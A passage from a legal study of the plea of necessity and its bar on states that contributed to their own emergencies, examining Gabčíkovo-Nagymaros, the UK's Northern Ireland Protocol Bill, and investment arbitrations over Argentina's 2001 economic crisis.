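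The argument fits better there. A tribunal would have to interpret the treaty to decide which dangers the parties had meant to accept, and could leave the plea available for the others. It would not have to say that Hungary had brought about a danger merely by knowing it was possible.

### What did Hungary know in 1977?

Slovakia produced much evidence that the effects were no surprise. In the International Court of Justice transcript, Wordsworth cited a 1973 joint list of 364 studies made before the project began. A later bibliography by the Hungarian Academy of Sciences includes 176 environmental studies from before 1977. Wordsworth also relied on a 1976 report by the UN Development Programme and the World Health Organization, produced by a five-year, $5 million programme. He said the report warned that water quality near Gabčíkovo could suffer if the old riverbed received little water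 and the plant ran in an extreme form of peak mode.

A few days earlier, Hungary's counsel Katherine Gorove had argued that Hungary had not acquiesced in 1977 to the risks known twenty years later. According to Hungary, the early studies were few, incomplete and unreliable, and scientists could not speak freely about controversial results.

Wordsworth argued that Hungary contradicted itself by dismissing the studies as inadequate when Slovakia cited them, but relying on studies from before May 1989 to justify stopping the work. He pointed out that the Academy had recommended postponing or abandoning the project in the mid-1980s, though on economic grounds, so its scientists were not entirely silent. He also asked what Hungary had learned between February 1989, when it requested faster work, and May, when it stopped the work. The only new evidence before the Court was a study from March, which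 in Slovakia's view did not show a state of necessity.

Part of this is convincing, because Hungary never gave a good scientific explanation for its change of mind in those three months. Herczegh's explanation was political. He said that some Hungarian leaders had wanted to make the project irreversible before opposition grew too strong, and that the political changes of 1989 stopped them. He meant this to put the speed-up in context, but it is among the more damaging things anyone said about Hungary's conduct. Trying to make a dangerous project irreversible comes much closer to contributing to an emergency than signing a treaty does, though a later government might ask why it should answer for its predecessor.

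The evidence about 1977 is weaker than the number of studies suggests. A list of 364 studies shows that people studied the project, but not what they found. On Budapest's wells, Wordsworth told the Court that the 1976 report had considered the changes in sediment and flow that Hungary now feared, and had concluded that they would not occur. If so, Hungary had considered the danger and experts had told it not to expect any harm, which makes it hard to say that Hungary knowingly accepted that harm.

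Slovakia had a stronger point about the wells. A 1976 agreement on the detailed plans mentioned the possible effects of dredging on the wells and obliged Hungary to do more research. If Hungary neglected that research, its omission would have left it less able to find a solution in time. The Court may have had something like this in mind, but it did not find that Hungary had failed to do the research.

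The Court's findings are also easier to reconcile if they are about risk. It held that the dangers were still too uncertain in 1989 to count as an established peril, but also that Hungary was presumably aware of the situation in 1977. Hungary could have known in 1977 that the project might do serious harm and that nobody was sure how much, but it can hardly have known about a peril that nobody could establish twelve years later.

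### Czechoslovakia's part

Hungary argued that Czechoslovakia had also helped cause the emergency. It accused Czechoslovakia of ignoring evident dangers, insisting that the work go on, and failing to research the project's environmental effects properly. According to Hungary, a 1976 agreement made Czechoslovakia responsible for that research, but Czechoslovakia did not assess the effects until September 1990. Slovakia replied that each state was responsible for research on the works in its own territory.

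Hungary first presented these failings as breaches of Articles 15 and 19 of the treaty. By the end of the case it was using them mainly to help explain how the state of necessity arose. In paragraph 58 the Court said it did not need to examine the argument.

That was a reasonable way to dispose of the case, because the plea failed for lack of an imminent peril and Czechoslovakia's conduct could not change that. It is harder to defend as a way of deciding who contributed to the alleged emergency. The Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that a state of necessity had existed, and said that Hungary had helped to create it. On the same assumption, Czechoslovakia's contribution should also have been relevant.

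Proof that Czechoslovakia also contributed would not automatically have saved Hungary's plea, but it might have affected the size of Hungary's share. It also bears directly on what Hungary knew, because the Court would have had less reason to presume that Hungary was well informed if Czechoslovakia had been responsible for the research and had failed to do it. It would also seem unfair to let Czechoslovakia's side benefit from a bar that applied only to Hungary, when both states had designed the project and were building it.

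The Court took a more balanced view of the dispute as a whole. According to its press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), it found both states in breach of their obligations and called on both to carry out the treaty in light of what had happened since 1989. It also accepted that building the Nagymaros dam no longer had any point, because both states had given up on peak operation. Herczegh took this as proof that the dam should not have been built in 1989 either. That does not quite follow. The dam had become pointless because the plan for running the system had changed, not because anyone had established that the dam would ruin Budapest's water.

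### The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill

In 2022 the United Kingdom made an argument that raises the same problem. When it left the European Union, it had agreed to the Northern Ireland Protocol, which kept many EU rules on goods in force in Northern Ireland to avoid a customs border on the island of Ireland. This meant new checks on goods arriving from Great Britain, and unionist parties objected. The Democratic Unionist Party's first minister resigned in February 2022. *Northern Ireland Protocol Bill*, from the think tank Institute for Government, recounts that his party refused to help form a new executive after the May election.

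On 13 June 2022 the British government introduced a bill to override parts of the Northern Ireland Protocol, including those on customs, the regulation of goods, state aid and the application of EU law (Hallak, *The UK's Northern Ireland Protocol Bill*, 2022). The government did not deny that this would mean failing to perform its obligations. In its published legal position, *Northern Ireland Protocol Bill* (2022), it relied on necessity under Article 25. The essential interests it named included stable social and political conditions in Northern Ireland and the working of the institutions created by the 1998 peace agreement. It said that the strain on these interests had left it with no other way to protect them.

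The obvious objection is that the government had negotiated and signed the Protocol itself. In its statement, it called the text "a difficult compromise" that it had reached with the EU. It dealt with contribution in two sentences, denying that it had contributed and then saying that the UK had made a "sovereign choice" to leave the EU's single market and customs union, and that the peril "was not inherent in the Protocol's provisions".

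The point about sovereignty doesn't help much, because a state may be fully entitled to make a choice and still contribute to its consequences. For example, a state may exercise its sovereignty by selling water from a reserve before a drought and still contribute to the shortage that follows.

The UK government's claim that the peril was not inherent in the Protocol is a denial that the UK had accepted the risk. The government said it had expected the EU to take Northern Ireland's circumstances into account when applying the Protocol. In its view, the peril came from how the Protocol worked in practice, which the UK could not have known when it signed. Hungary had made a similar argument about its early studies.

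But elsewhere in the same statement the government blamed "serious societal and economic difficulties occasioned by the Protocol". If the Protocol caused the difficulties, it is hard to maintain that they had nothing to do with its terms.

The reasoning in paragraph 57 would also count against the UK. The Court inferred from the environmental clauses in the 1977 treaty that Hungary had the environment in mind. Article 16 of the Protocol is a comparable clause. It allows either side to take safeguard measures if the Protocol leads to serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties that are likely to persist. A tribunal following the Court's approach could easily conclude that the UK knew when it signed that such difficulties were possible.

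However, Article 16 can support the opposite conclusion about risk. By including an emergency clause, the UK made clear that it had not agreed to bear serious difficulties without relief. But this creates a problem for the government, because the clause then looks like a lawful alternative to breaking the Protocol. The government maintained that the conditions for using Article 16 had been met since July 2021, so it would have had to explain why measures under that article were not enough, and its published statement does not do so.

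As in Hungary's case, the plea faced problems even before the question of contribution arose. *The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill*, another commentary from the Institute for Government, observes that a bill likely to take many months to get through Parliament is an odd response to an imminent peril. According to the Institute for Government, Jonathan Jones, a former head of the Government Legal Department, argued that the government had given no evidence that it met what he called an "extremely high test". The legal commentator David Allen Green (2022), in *The bare "necessity"*, dismissed the statement as "a lack of a legal position".

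The objection that the UK contributed to the situation is less clear-cut than these objections to the rest of its plea. The UK's case is somewhat worse than Hungary's, because Hungary stopped work before the Nagymaros dam could cause the feared harm, whereas the Protocol was already in operation and, by the government's own account, already doing damage. The UK's decisions to leave the single market and customs union and to accept the Protocol both helped bring that damage about. But the political crisis also depended on how the EU applied the rules and on a political party's refusal to share power. A tribunal would have had to decide whether the UK's part was substantial, and whether agreeing to an arrangement counts as contributing to the reaction against it.

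No tribunal had the chance to rule on the question, because the UK and the EU agreed on changes to the Protocol in February 2023, known as the Windsor Framework, and the British government abandoned the bill before it became law.

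## Why did tribunals disagree about Argentina's part in its 2001 crisis?

Most of the tribunals that heard Argentina's plea of necessity thought that both its own policies and shocks from abroad had helped cause the crisis, but they had no agreed method for deciding whether Argentina's share was substantial. One tribunal saw no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed at all. The tribunals also disagreed about whether an emergency clause in the investment treaty between Argentina and the United States made the contribution bar irrelevant, and this explains more of the results than their disagreement about Argentina's share does.

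### How Argentina's economy collapsed

Argentina fixed its currency to the US dollar in April 1991 to end hyperinflation. From 1992 one peso was worth one dollar, and the law in principle required the central bank to hold enough foreign currency to back all the money it issued. Inflation fell from 27 per cent a month in early 1991 to single digits a year by 1993, and the economy grew by an average of nearly 6 per cent a year between 1991 and 1998. These figures come from *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), by the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments struggling to pay their foreign bills and had financing arrangements with Argentina for almost the whole period.

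Under the fixed rate, Argentina could not respond to a recession by letting its currency fall to make exports cheaper, and its central bank could not freely create money. The government could still borrow and spend, but only if it had kept its debts low in the good years. Instead, public debt rose from 28 per cent of GDP in 1992 to 41 per cent in 1998, although the economy grew in every year but one. From 1994 the government missed its deficit target every year. It also had to recognise old liabilities outside the budget, averaging more than 2 per cent of GDP a year, such as pension benefits that courts ordered it to pay.

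Several foreign shocks hit Argentina from the second half of 1998. Russia defaulted on its debts that August, and lenders pulled back from emerging markets. Prices for Argentina's commodity exports fell. The dollar rose against the euro, and the peso, which was pegged to the dollar, rose with it. In early 1999, Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency. Argentine goods were now too expensive abroad. Since the peso could not fall, wages and prices had to, but wages fell too slowly to prevent a long recession.

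| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 3.8% | −3.4% | −0.8% | −4.4% | −10.9% |
| Government balance, share of GDP | −2.1% | −4.2% | −3.6% | −6.2% | −12.8% |
| Public debt, share of GDP | 40.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 62.2% | no figure |

Argentina's debt was risky even at 62 per cent of GDP, a level that would not alarm many governments, because much of it was in foreign currency and the country exported too little to earn many of the dollars it needed for the payments. Interest also made up a growing part of the deficit. Without it, the government would have had a surplus of 0.5 per cent of GDP in 2000 instead of a deficit of 3.6 per cent. The interest bill depended on both how much Argentina had borrowed and the rates nervous lenders were charging, so the deficit figures do not separate domestic causes from foreign ones.

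By late 2000 Argentina could no longer borrow from private lenders on ordinary terms. The IMF raised its commitments to $22 billion over the following year, but Argentina kept missing the targets attached to the money. In 2001 the government announced improvised measures without consulting the IMF, including tax exemptions for struggling industries and a plan to tie the peso partly to the euro. Investors saw many of these as desperate or impractical.

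In December 2001 the government restricted withdrawals from bank accounts, and the IMF withheld its next payment. Riots followed, the president resigned, and Argentina defaulted on part of its foreign debt. It ended the peso's parity with the dollar in January 2002. By the end of that year a dollar cost 3.4 pesos, unemployment had passed 20 per cent, and output was nearly 20 per cent below its 1998 level.

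### Weak finances and foreign shocks

Economists disagree about whether weak public finances, the fixed exchange rate or foreign shocks mattered most. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thought the causes were difficult to rank, but it separated the weaknesses that made Argentina vulnerable from the events that set off the crisis. If the shocks had not come when they did, Argentina might have avoided a crisis in 2001, but it would have remained exposed to the next shock. Budget surpluses in the 1990s would have made the same shocks harmful rather than catastrophic.

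On this account, Argentina's crisis resembles the example of the state that sold part of a city's water reserve before a drought. The office traced Argentina's vulnerability to combining loose budgets with a fixed exchange rate, since a country that cannot devalue or print money needs unusually sound public finances. It concluded that the crisis resulted from Argentine policymakers' failure to correct this in time.

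The IMF's own evaluators have some reason to blame the borrower, but they also criticised the IMF for supporting weak policies for too long. In October 1998, when the trouble was already beginning, the IMF's managing director had called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary". The fixed exchange rate was so popular at home that even the main opposition party promised in the 1999 election to keep it.

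In 1980, Roberto Ago warned that "contributed" might be a somewhat strict test. He had in mind a state with lax finances, and Argentina closely resembled it.

### How a tariff freeze became a treaty claim

Argentina needed foreign buyers when it sold its state gas monopoly in the 1990s, so it gave the new gas companies long licences that protected them against inflation and devaluation. The companies calculated their charges in dollars and converted them into pesos when they billed customers. They could adjust the charges every six months in line with US producer prices. The government also promised not to freeze the charges, and not to change the basic rules of a licence without the company's consent.

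CMS, a Michigan company, bought 29 per cent of one of Argentina's two gas transport companies. Its case became the first major test of Argentina's plea of necessity. The tribunal gave its reasons in the *Award* (2005) of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers many arbitrations between investors and states.

The dispute began before the collapse. By 1999 prices were falling in Argentina but rising in the United States, so the promised adjustment would have made gas more expensive during a recession. The gas companies agreed to delay the increase for six months, on the understanding that they would recover the money later. In July 2000 they agreed to a longer delay, but in August an Argentine court suspended the adjustment. CMS filed its claim in July 2001.

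The Emergency Law of January 2002 then did far more damage to the investors. It ended the calculation of tariffs in dollars and their link to US prices, and converted each dollar of the tariff into one peso. A one-peso charge was worth a dollar in December 2001 but only about 29 cents a year later, when the exchange rate was 3.4 pesos to the dollar. A gas company that had borrowed in dollars still owed the same amount in dollars.

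Investors argued that Argentina had broken its treaty promises to treat them fairly and to honour its commitments to them. Argentina denied this, and argued that even if it had breached the treaties, necessity excused it. LG&E, Enron and Sempra were American companies with shares in Argentine gas businesses. The British company National Grid had invested in electricity transmission, and Continental Casualty was an American insurer whose Argentine business held financial assets that the emergency measures affected.

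### Mixed causes and opposite findings

In *CMS* (2005), Argentina blamed the crisis mostly on external factors, while CMS said that most of the causes were domestic. The tribunal rejected both accounts in paragraph 328 and found that the roots of the crisis "extend both ways", as in most crises of this kind. It described this as an unavoidable result of a global economy.

In paragraph 329 the tribunal found that Argentina's contribution had been substantial. It traced the crisis to the earlier crisis of the 1980s and to government policies of the 1990s that "reached a zenith in 2002 and thereafter". It concluded that these policies and their shortcomings had "significantly contributed" to the emergency, and that external factors had added to the difficulties but did not relieve Argentina of responsibility.

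In these two paragraphs, the tribunal named no specific policy or external shock and cited no economist. If crises in a global economy unavoidably have both domestic and external causes, finding both in Argentina is little evidence of how much Argentina contributed. The tribunal needed a further reason to call that contribution substantial, and it gave only a reference to two decades of policy. Some of that history weighs against the conclusion, since Argentina adopted the fixed exchange rate to end the inflation of the 1980s. Policies that reached their height after January 2002 also cannot have caused an emergency that had already begun.

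The tribunal's conclusion is easier to defend than its reasoning. It could have pointed to the growing debt, the missed deficit targets and the spending before the 1999 election. The IMF's evaluation, published the year before the award, explains how these turned bad luck into a collapse.

**LG&E (2006).** Seventeen months later, another tribunal considered much the same measures under the same treaty. It found "no serious evidence in the record that Argentina contributed to the crisis" (ICSID, *Decision on Liability*, 2006, paragraph 257). It excused Argentina's breaches between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003, a period that began with the restrictions on bank withdrawals and ended, in the tribunal's view, with the election of a new president. The investors had to bear their losses for those months.

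The tribunal reasoned in paragraph 256 that the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, and that the government had shown a desire to reduce its severity by every available means. The first reason depends on who bears the burden of proof. The second concerns Argentina's behavior after the crisis began, which does not show what caused it.

Most of the tribunal's economic evidence also concerned the effects of the crisis. In paragraphs 232 to 236 it described a 60 per cent fall in the stock market, the loss of $11 billion from the central bank's reserves in three months, hospitals without basic supplies, and a quarter of the population unable to afford enough food. These figures show how grave the peril was, but not whether Argentina had contributed to it. In this part of its decision, the tribunal did not discuss the public debt of the 1990s or consider the fixed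 exchange rate as a cause.

Nouriel Roubini, an American economist, testified for Argentina. The *LG&E* tribunal cited him on the remedy but not on the causes of the crisis. It accepted that the government had to change thousands of utility contracts at once and renegotiate them later.

The *Enron* tribunal (2007) returned to the approach in *CMS*. It found that the truth lay somewhere between the two sides' accounts, and that Argentina had to some extent contributed substantially to the crisis (paras. 311–312). It reasoned that no single administration was responsible, because the problem had been growing for a decade, but that the state had to answer as a whole. Marval's *Argentina again condemned by an ICSID Tribunal* (2007), a note from an Argentine law firm, reported that the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay $106.2 million plus interest.

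The reasoning in the Sempra *Award* (ICSID, 2007) is almost the same, in places word for word, but the tribunal set out the economic evidence in more detail (paragraphs 336 to 342).

Sempra's expert, the Chilean economist Sebastián Edwards, argued that Argentina had caused the crisis mainly through its own mistakes before and during 2001, and that external shocks had played a limited part. He pointed to its failure in the 1990s to control public spending, free up the labour market and open foreign trade. Roubini, again testifying for Argentina, blamed mostly external shocks for triggering the crisis, but accepted that an inflexible economy, budget deficits and growing debt had helped to bring down the fixed exchange rate.

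The two economists' explanations were compatible. Roubini described what set off the crisis, and Edwards described what had left Argentina unable to withstand it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office had combined the two explanations in a 2004 evaluation to which Roubini contributed. The economists disagreed about how much weight to give each cause, and the tribunal had to settle that question before it could call Argentina's contribution substantial.

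The *Sempra* tribunal considered whether the crisis had domestic or foreign causes and put the truth "somewhere in the middle" (paragraph 353). It then inferred that there had "to some extent been a substantial contribution", so that the burden could not fall "entirely on exogenous factors" (paragraph 354). But if foreign shocks were not the whole cause, this shows only that Argentina contributed something. The tribunal did not decide whether that contribution was substantial enough to meet the threshold that the ILC's commentary had added.

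The *National Grid* tribunal (2008) was more specific. In paragraph 260, it named Argentina's foreign debt, budget policies and rigid labour market as internal factors under the government's control. These had created the conditions for a crisis, which developed when external factors came into play in the late 1990s. The IMF's evaluation describes the same sequence. This is the most convincing of the findings against Argentina because the tribunal identified both the policies and how they made the shocks worse, although it too gave no measure of what counts as a substantial contribution.

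### Was the contribution finding decisive?

These contradictory findings mattered less than they might seem to, because Argentina would have lost both *CMS* and *Sempra* even without the contribution bar, just as Hungary would have lost before the International Court of Justice. The *CMS* tribunal thought the crisis, though severe, was not grave enough to excuse the breach. It also found in paragraph 324 that Argentina had other options. Economists had suggested, for example, adopting the dollar outright or subsidising the people and industries worst affected. The *Sempra* tribunal rejected the plea on similar grounds.

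The *LG&E* tribunal had already excused Argentina under the treaty's own emergency clause when it reached the question of whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis. It discussed Article 25 only because the article supported that result, and stated in paragraph 258 that its analysis of Article 25 "alone does not establish Argentina's defense".

That may be why the reasoning on contribution is so thin. A tribunal that has already reached its result has little reason to examine the economic history of the 1990s in detail. Later tribunals still cited these passages as if they had settled a difficult question.

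### Article XI and the missing contribution bar

Article XI of the US–Argentina investment treaty provides that the treaty "shall not preclude" measures necessary to maintain public order, to fulfil obligations concerning international peace and security, or to protect a state's "own essential security interests". It does not require a measure to be the only way to protect those interests, or mention whether the state helped cause the emergency.

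Argentina argued that each state could judge for itself when it needed to use the clause, subject only to a test of good faith. The *CMS*, *LG&E* and *Sempra* tribunals all rejected this argument, though they accepted that an economic crisis could in principle threaten essential security interests. It was harder to decide what Argentina then had to prove.

The *CMS* tribunal concluded in paragraph 374 that it had to examine whether the emergency met the conditions of both customary law and the treaty. Because Argentina had failed under Article 25, it failed under Article XI as well.

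The *Sempra* tribunal explained this approach more fully. The treaty does not define an essential security interest or set out when a state may plead necessity, so the tribunal turned to customary law for the missing elements. In paragraph 376 it called the treaty provision "inseparable from the customary law standard". Argentina's experts, the law professors Anne-Marie Slaughter and William Burke-White, had argued that a specific treaty rule should displace the general one. The tribunal accepted the principle but thought the treaty left too much undefined for the principle to apply. It saw no need for a further review under Article XI because it had already found that Argentina did not satisfy Article 25.

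A tribunal can reasonably consult customary law when a treaty uses an undefined term. That might help it decide what "essential" means, but it does not make every other limit in Article 25 apply too. The contribution bar is a separate rule that does not define any word in Article XI, and the two governments left it out of their treaty. An emergency clause would also add little to a treaty if it only repeated a defence that every state already has.

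In September 2007, an annulment committee decided Argentina's request to set aside the *CMS* award. Its members included James Crawford, the ILC's former special rapporteur. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the committee found that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by treating the two defences as the same. The committee acknowledged that their language was somewhat similar, but the treaty clause does not contain the limits on the customary plea.

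The committee also explained that the two rules apply at different stages. If Article XI covers a measure, the treaty's protections do not apply to it, so the state has not broken the treaty. Article 25 matters only once a tribunal has found a breach and must decide whether to excuse it. The *CMS* tribunal should therefore have started with Article XI.

Even so, the committee left almost the whole award in place, including the damages. *CMS v. Argentina* (2018), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that an annulment committee cannot correct even a manifest error of law. The committee considered that the tribunal had applied Article XI, though badly.

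The *Sempra* tribunal issued its award, which was annulled in 2010, three days after the *CMS* committee's decision and more than two months after closing its own proceedings. It made the same error as the *CMS* tribunal. According to ICSID's *Decision on Annulment*, Sempra argued that a manifest error of law was not a ground for annulment and that the tribunal had not exceeded its powers.

This time the committee annulled the award. It decided that the *Sempra* tribunal had applied Article 25 instead of Article XI, and that failing to apply the governing law was a manifest excess of power. The tribunal had made this conclusion easier to reach by writing that it did not need to review the measures separately under Article XI.

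The difference between applying a clause badly and not applying it is small, but it left two investors with similar awards in very different positions. Another committee annulled the *Enron* award a month later, partly because of how the tribunal had applied Article 25. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news service, the two annulments left tribunals uncertain about how to apply such emergency clauses. The annulments removed the findings against Argentina, but neither committee decided that Argentina should have won.

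The 2008 *Continental Casualty* tribunal applied Article XI separately. It took the meaning of "necessary" largely from international trade law, where a panel asks how much a measure contributed to its aim and whether the state had a reasonable alternative that would have done less harm to trade. This test is easier to satisfy than the "only way" condition. Argentina won on most of the claim but lost on its restructuring of some treasury bills, which came much later, when the worst of the crisis was over.

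The tribunal still asked whether different policies earlier would have made the emergency measures unnecessary. It did not hold the policies of the 1990s against Argentina, noting that the IMF and others abroad had supported them.

This seems a sensible way to read the clause. If earlier conduct were irrelevant, a government could create an emergency on purpose and then truthfully claim it needed to act. The word "necessary" gives a tribunal some room to prevent that. But the tribunal's test is easier on the state than the contribution bar, because it depends on whether the state had a reasonable alternative at the time, while Article 25(2)(b) depends only on whether the state contributed. A government can contribute substantially to a crisis by following policies that most experts thought were sound.

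### Evidence, legal test or treaty clause?

| Case | Year | Did Argentina's contribution count against it? | Role of Article XI | Plea or emergency defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 2005 | Yes | Merged with Article 25 | Failed; award mostly survived annulment |
| LG&E | 2006 | No | Applied separately | Succeeded for about 17 months |
| Enron | 2007 | Yes | Merged with Article 25 | Failed; award annulled in 2010 |
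| Sempra | 2007 | Yes | Merged with Article 25 | Failed; award annulled in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty | 2008 | No | Applied separately | Succeeded for most measures |
| National Grid | 2008 | Yes | Not in the treaty | Failed |
| Impregilo | 2011 | Yes | Not in the treaty | Failed |
| Urbaser | 2016 | No | Not in the treaty | Succeeded |

The arbitrators' personal views do not easily explain the split. Francisco Rezek sat on both the *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals, and Albert Jan van den Berg sat on both *LG&E* and *Enron*. Each joined one decision that found Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis and another that found no serious evidence that it had contributed at all. But Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra*, and Marc Lalonde sat with him on two of them. These three awards repeat much the same reasoning, so they are not three fully independent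 assessments of the crisis.

Evidence probably explains part of the difference between *LG&E* and the other awards. Edwards, who gave the fullest account in *Sempra* of Argentina's mistakes, did not testify for LG&E. A tribunal can decide only on what the parties put before it, and the *LG&E* tribunal's finding was about "the record". As a description of the Argentine economy, though, the finding is very hard to accept. The IMF had published its evaluation several months before the *LG&E* hearing, and in *Sempra* Argentina's own expert accepted that domestic policy had played a part.

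The *Sempra* tribunal noted in paragraph 346 that *LG&E* differed from *CMS* and *Enron* in its assessment of the facts as well as its reading of the treaty. But it was referring to facts about how severe the crisis was. For example, Argentina had five presidents within a few days. The *LG&E* tribunal counted this among the signs that the state was close to collapse, while the *Sempra* tribunal called it an "orderly constitutional transition" and took it as evidence that the constitution still worked. Nobody disputed what had happened, so better evidence would not have settled this disagreement.

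Differences in the legal test they applied better explain why the tribunals disagreed about contribution. The *CMS* and *Sempra* tribunals quoted or used the ILC's word "substantial", but in practice they came close to treating any real domestic cause as enough. The *LG&E* tribunal did not mention the threshold. It wrote of a state that had "contributed to cause the emergency", and of fault, which suggests that it was looking for something worse than imprudent budgets. On the same evidence, Argentina's conduct would meet a test of domestic cause but might not meet a test of culpability.

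The results best match whether the treaty had a clause like Article XI and how the tribunal applied it. Argentina won both cases in which the tribunal applied Article XI separately from Article 25, and lost all three in which the tribunal merged the two. It also lost two of the three cases under treaties without such a clause.

There are only eight cases, and the pattern may overstate the effect of the clause. A tribunal that already thought the crisis was grave enough to excuse Argentina had good reason to prefer the more lenient test. The *CMS* tribunal found that there had been no total economic and social collapse, and it might well have rejected the defence under Article XI too. But if it had applied that clause correctly, it could not have relied on the contribution bar to do so.

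*Urbaser* does not fit the pattern. The claim arose under Argentina's treaty with Spain, so the tribunal could not rely on Article XI. It applied Article 25 to the same crisis and decade of borrowing that the *CMS* tribunal had considered, and it accepted Argentina's plea of necessity.

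## Must the state have been at fault?

Article 25(2)(b) does not mention fault, and tribunals disagree about whether an innocent contribution is enough to bar the plea of necessity. The *Urbaser* tribunal accepted Argentina's plea in 2016 because it thought the bar applied only if a state had aimed at the emergency or known that it would follow. In 2011, the *Impregilo* tribunal had rejected the plea because it thought that well-meant mistakes could count as a contribution. The two investors held shares in the same water company, which makes the decisions unusually easy to compare.

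### Five possible standards

Sloane asks whether "contributed" refers to a state's conduct or to its fault, because national legal systems differ on the same point. If conduct is enough, a tribunal needs to establish only what the state did and what followed. If fault matters, the tribunal must also ask what the state knew or should have known.

| Standard | The state loses the plea if |
|---|---|
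| Bare causation | its conduct helped to bring about the emergency, however blameless it was |
| Negligence | a reasonable government would have seen the danger and acted differently |
| Recklessness | it knew of a serious risk of an emergency and took that risk without good reason |
| Knowledge | it knew that an emergency was practically certain to follow |
| Intent | it acted in order to bring the emergency about |

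A tribunal could combine any of these with the ILC's requirement that the contribution be substantial.

The wording favours a test of causation alone, because "contributed" describes an effect and not a state of mind. The Articles also set no general requirement of fault for breaking an obligation, so it would not be strange for a state to lose a defence without fault. The commentary on necessity does not mention good faith, which weakly supports the same reading.

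The argument for requiring fault rests on the purpose of the bar, which tribunals and writers usually trace to the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (Diamond 2021) cites the 1927 *Chorzów Factory* case for that principle. In that case, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a party cannot complain of another's failure to perform if it prevented the performance "by some illegal act". Many bad policies are not illegal. International law does not generally forbid a government to borrow too much, for example, so a principle about wrongs does not obviously apply to a state that did so.

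The few older authorities lean towards requiring fault before a state loses the plea. Manton notes that the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf allowed necessity only to a party that was not at fault for the situation, while Grotius and Vattel set no such condition. Manton also cites a 1905 decision involving Venezuela, which had granted a French company a concession on territory that Colombia claimed. The commission hearing the case accepted what amounted to a defence of necessity when the dispute threatened to lead to war, even though it called the grant a "grave error".

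### What the Enron committee decided

The committee that annulled the *Enron* award gave the most careful discussion of the possible readings. In ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), the committee thought it self-evident that "contributed" could have more than one meaning. A tribunal therefore had to choose a meaning, openly or by assumption, before applying the rule.

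Under what the committee called the most literal interpretation, any causal link between the state's conduct and the emergency defeats the plea, no matter how small the contribution was, whether the state was to blame, or whether it could have foreseen the result.

The committee did not think the *Enron* tribunal had read the rule that way. The tribunal had described the bar as a general principle that stops a party from taking legal advantage of its own fault, which implies that some fault is necessary. But when the committee asked whether the state must have intended to bring about the emergency, or whether recklessness, negligence or "some even lesser degree of fault" would be enough, it found no answer in the award.

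The tribunal had relied instead on a report by Sebastián Edwards, the economist who also testified for Sempra. Edwards blamed the crisis mainly on Argentina's own "misguided policies", and the tribunal concluded from this that Argentina had contributed substantially.

The committee did not dispute Edwards's economics. It objected that he had answered an economic question, while Article 25(2)(b) poses a legal one. In its view, the tribunal should have taken three steps:

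1. Find the facts, using Edwards's report along with the other evidence.
2. Work out what Article 25(2)(b) requires, and apply those requirements to the facts.
3. Conclude whether Argentina had "contributed to the situation of necessity".

The tribunal had skipped the second step. The committee treated this as a failure to apply the governing law, which is a ground for annulment.

The missing step matters because an economist can call a policy misguided for reasons that have little to do with fault. The policy may have produced less growth than an alternative would have, or it may look foolish only because of data that nobody had at the time. A tribunal cannot tell from either judgement whether officials should have known better, or whether it matters legally if they could not have known.

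This is a convincing criticism of the tribunal's reasoning, but it is less clear that it justified annulment. The committee acknowledged that neither side appeared to have argued about the legal meaning of "contributed". The tribunal had also used the ILC's word "substantial", so it arguably applied the right rule badly. Three years earlier, the *CMS* committee had left an award in place despite a manifest error of law.

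The ICSID committee annulled the finding that Argentina could not plead necessity, and with it the findings on the treaty's emergency clause, breach and damages, because these depended on that finding. But the committee had no power to replace them with its own. Only a new tribunal could have decided whether Argentina was entitled to the defence, and only if one side had resubmitted the case.

The committee therefore insisted only that a tribunal choose a test and apply it. It described the literal reading as one possibility but did not adopt it, and it left open whether fault is necessary, what degree of fault would be enough, and whether Argentina was at fault.

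### One water company, two answers

Impregilo, an Italian company, and Urbaser, a Spanish one, both invested in Aguas del Gran Buenos Aires (AGBA), which took over water and sewage services in part of the province of Buenos Aires in early 2000. The emergency measures of 2002 cut the value of AGBA's tariffs, as they did for the gas companies. Neither investor's treaty contained an emergency clause like Article XI of the US treaty, so both tribunals had to apply Article 25.

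In *Impregilo* (2011), the tribunal accepted that the crisis had put Argentina's economic and social stability in grave and imminent peril. It did not decide whether the emergency measures were the only way to respond, because it thought Argentina's contribution to the crisis was enough to defeat the plea. This makes *Impregilo* a rare case in which the contribution bar was the stated reason for rejecting the plea rather than an additional one.

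Diamond recounts that the tribunal was willing to count conduct as a contribution if it was deliberate, reckless or negligent, or involved "a lesser degree of fault". It added that a contribution could result from "well-intended but ill-conceived policies". The tribunal called this common sense, reasoning that if the bar required intent, a tribunal would have to attribute underhanded motives to a government, or more often to several successive governments.

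The tribunal found that Argentina had failed for years to exercise fiscal discipline. Its heavy public debt and inflexible markets had left it unable to cope with shocks from abroad, and the tribunal considered this a substantial contribution to the crisis.

The argument about motives counts against requiring intent, but not against lower standards, because a tribunal can find that a government was careless without accusing anyone of bad faith. The phrase "ill-conceived" is also ambiguous. It could mean that sensible officials would have rejected the policy when it was adopted, which is a negligence test, or only that the policy turned out badly, which is close to a test of bare causation. Manton adds that identifying ill-conceived policies may be even harder than identifying intended ones.

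Brigitte Stern, one of the three arbitrators, was not convinced that the evidence showed a substantial contribution. She thought tribunals should not lightly assume that a state had contributed to an economic crisis. In another Argentine case a few months later, *El Paso*, she asked whether the United States should answer for the worldwide subprime crisis because its securities regulator had not watched the banks closely enough. Her example is a fair test of the majority's approach, because poor bank supervision is the kind of well-meant failure that "a lesser degree of fault" would seem to cover.

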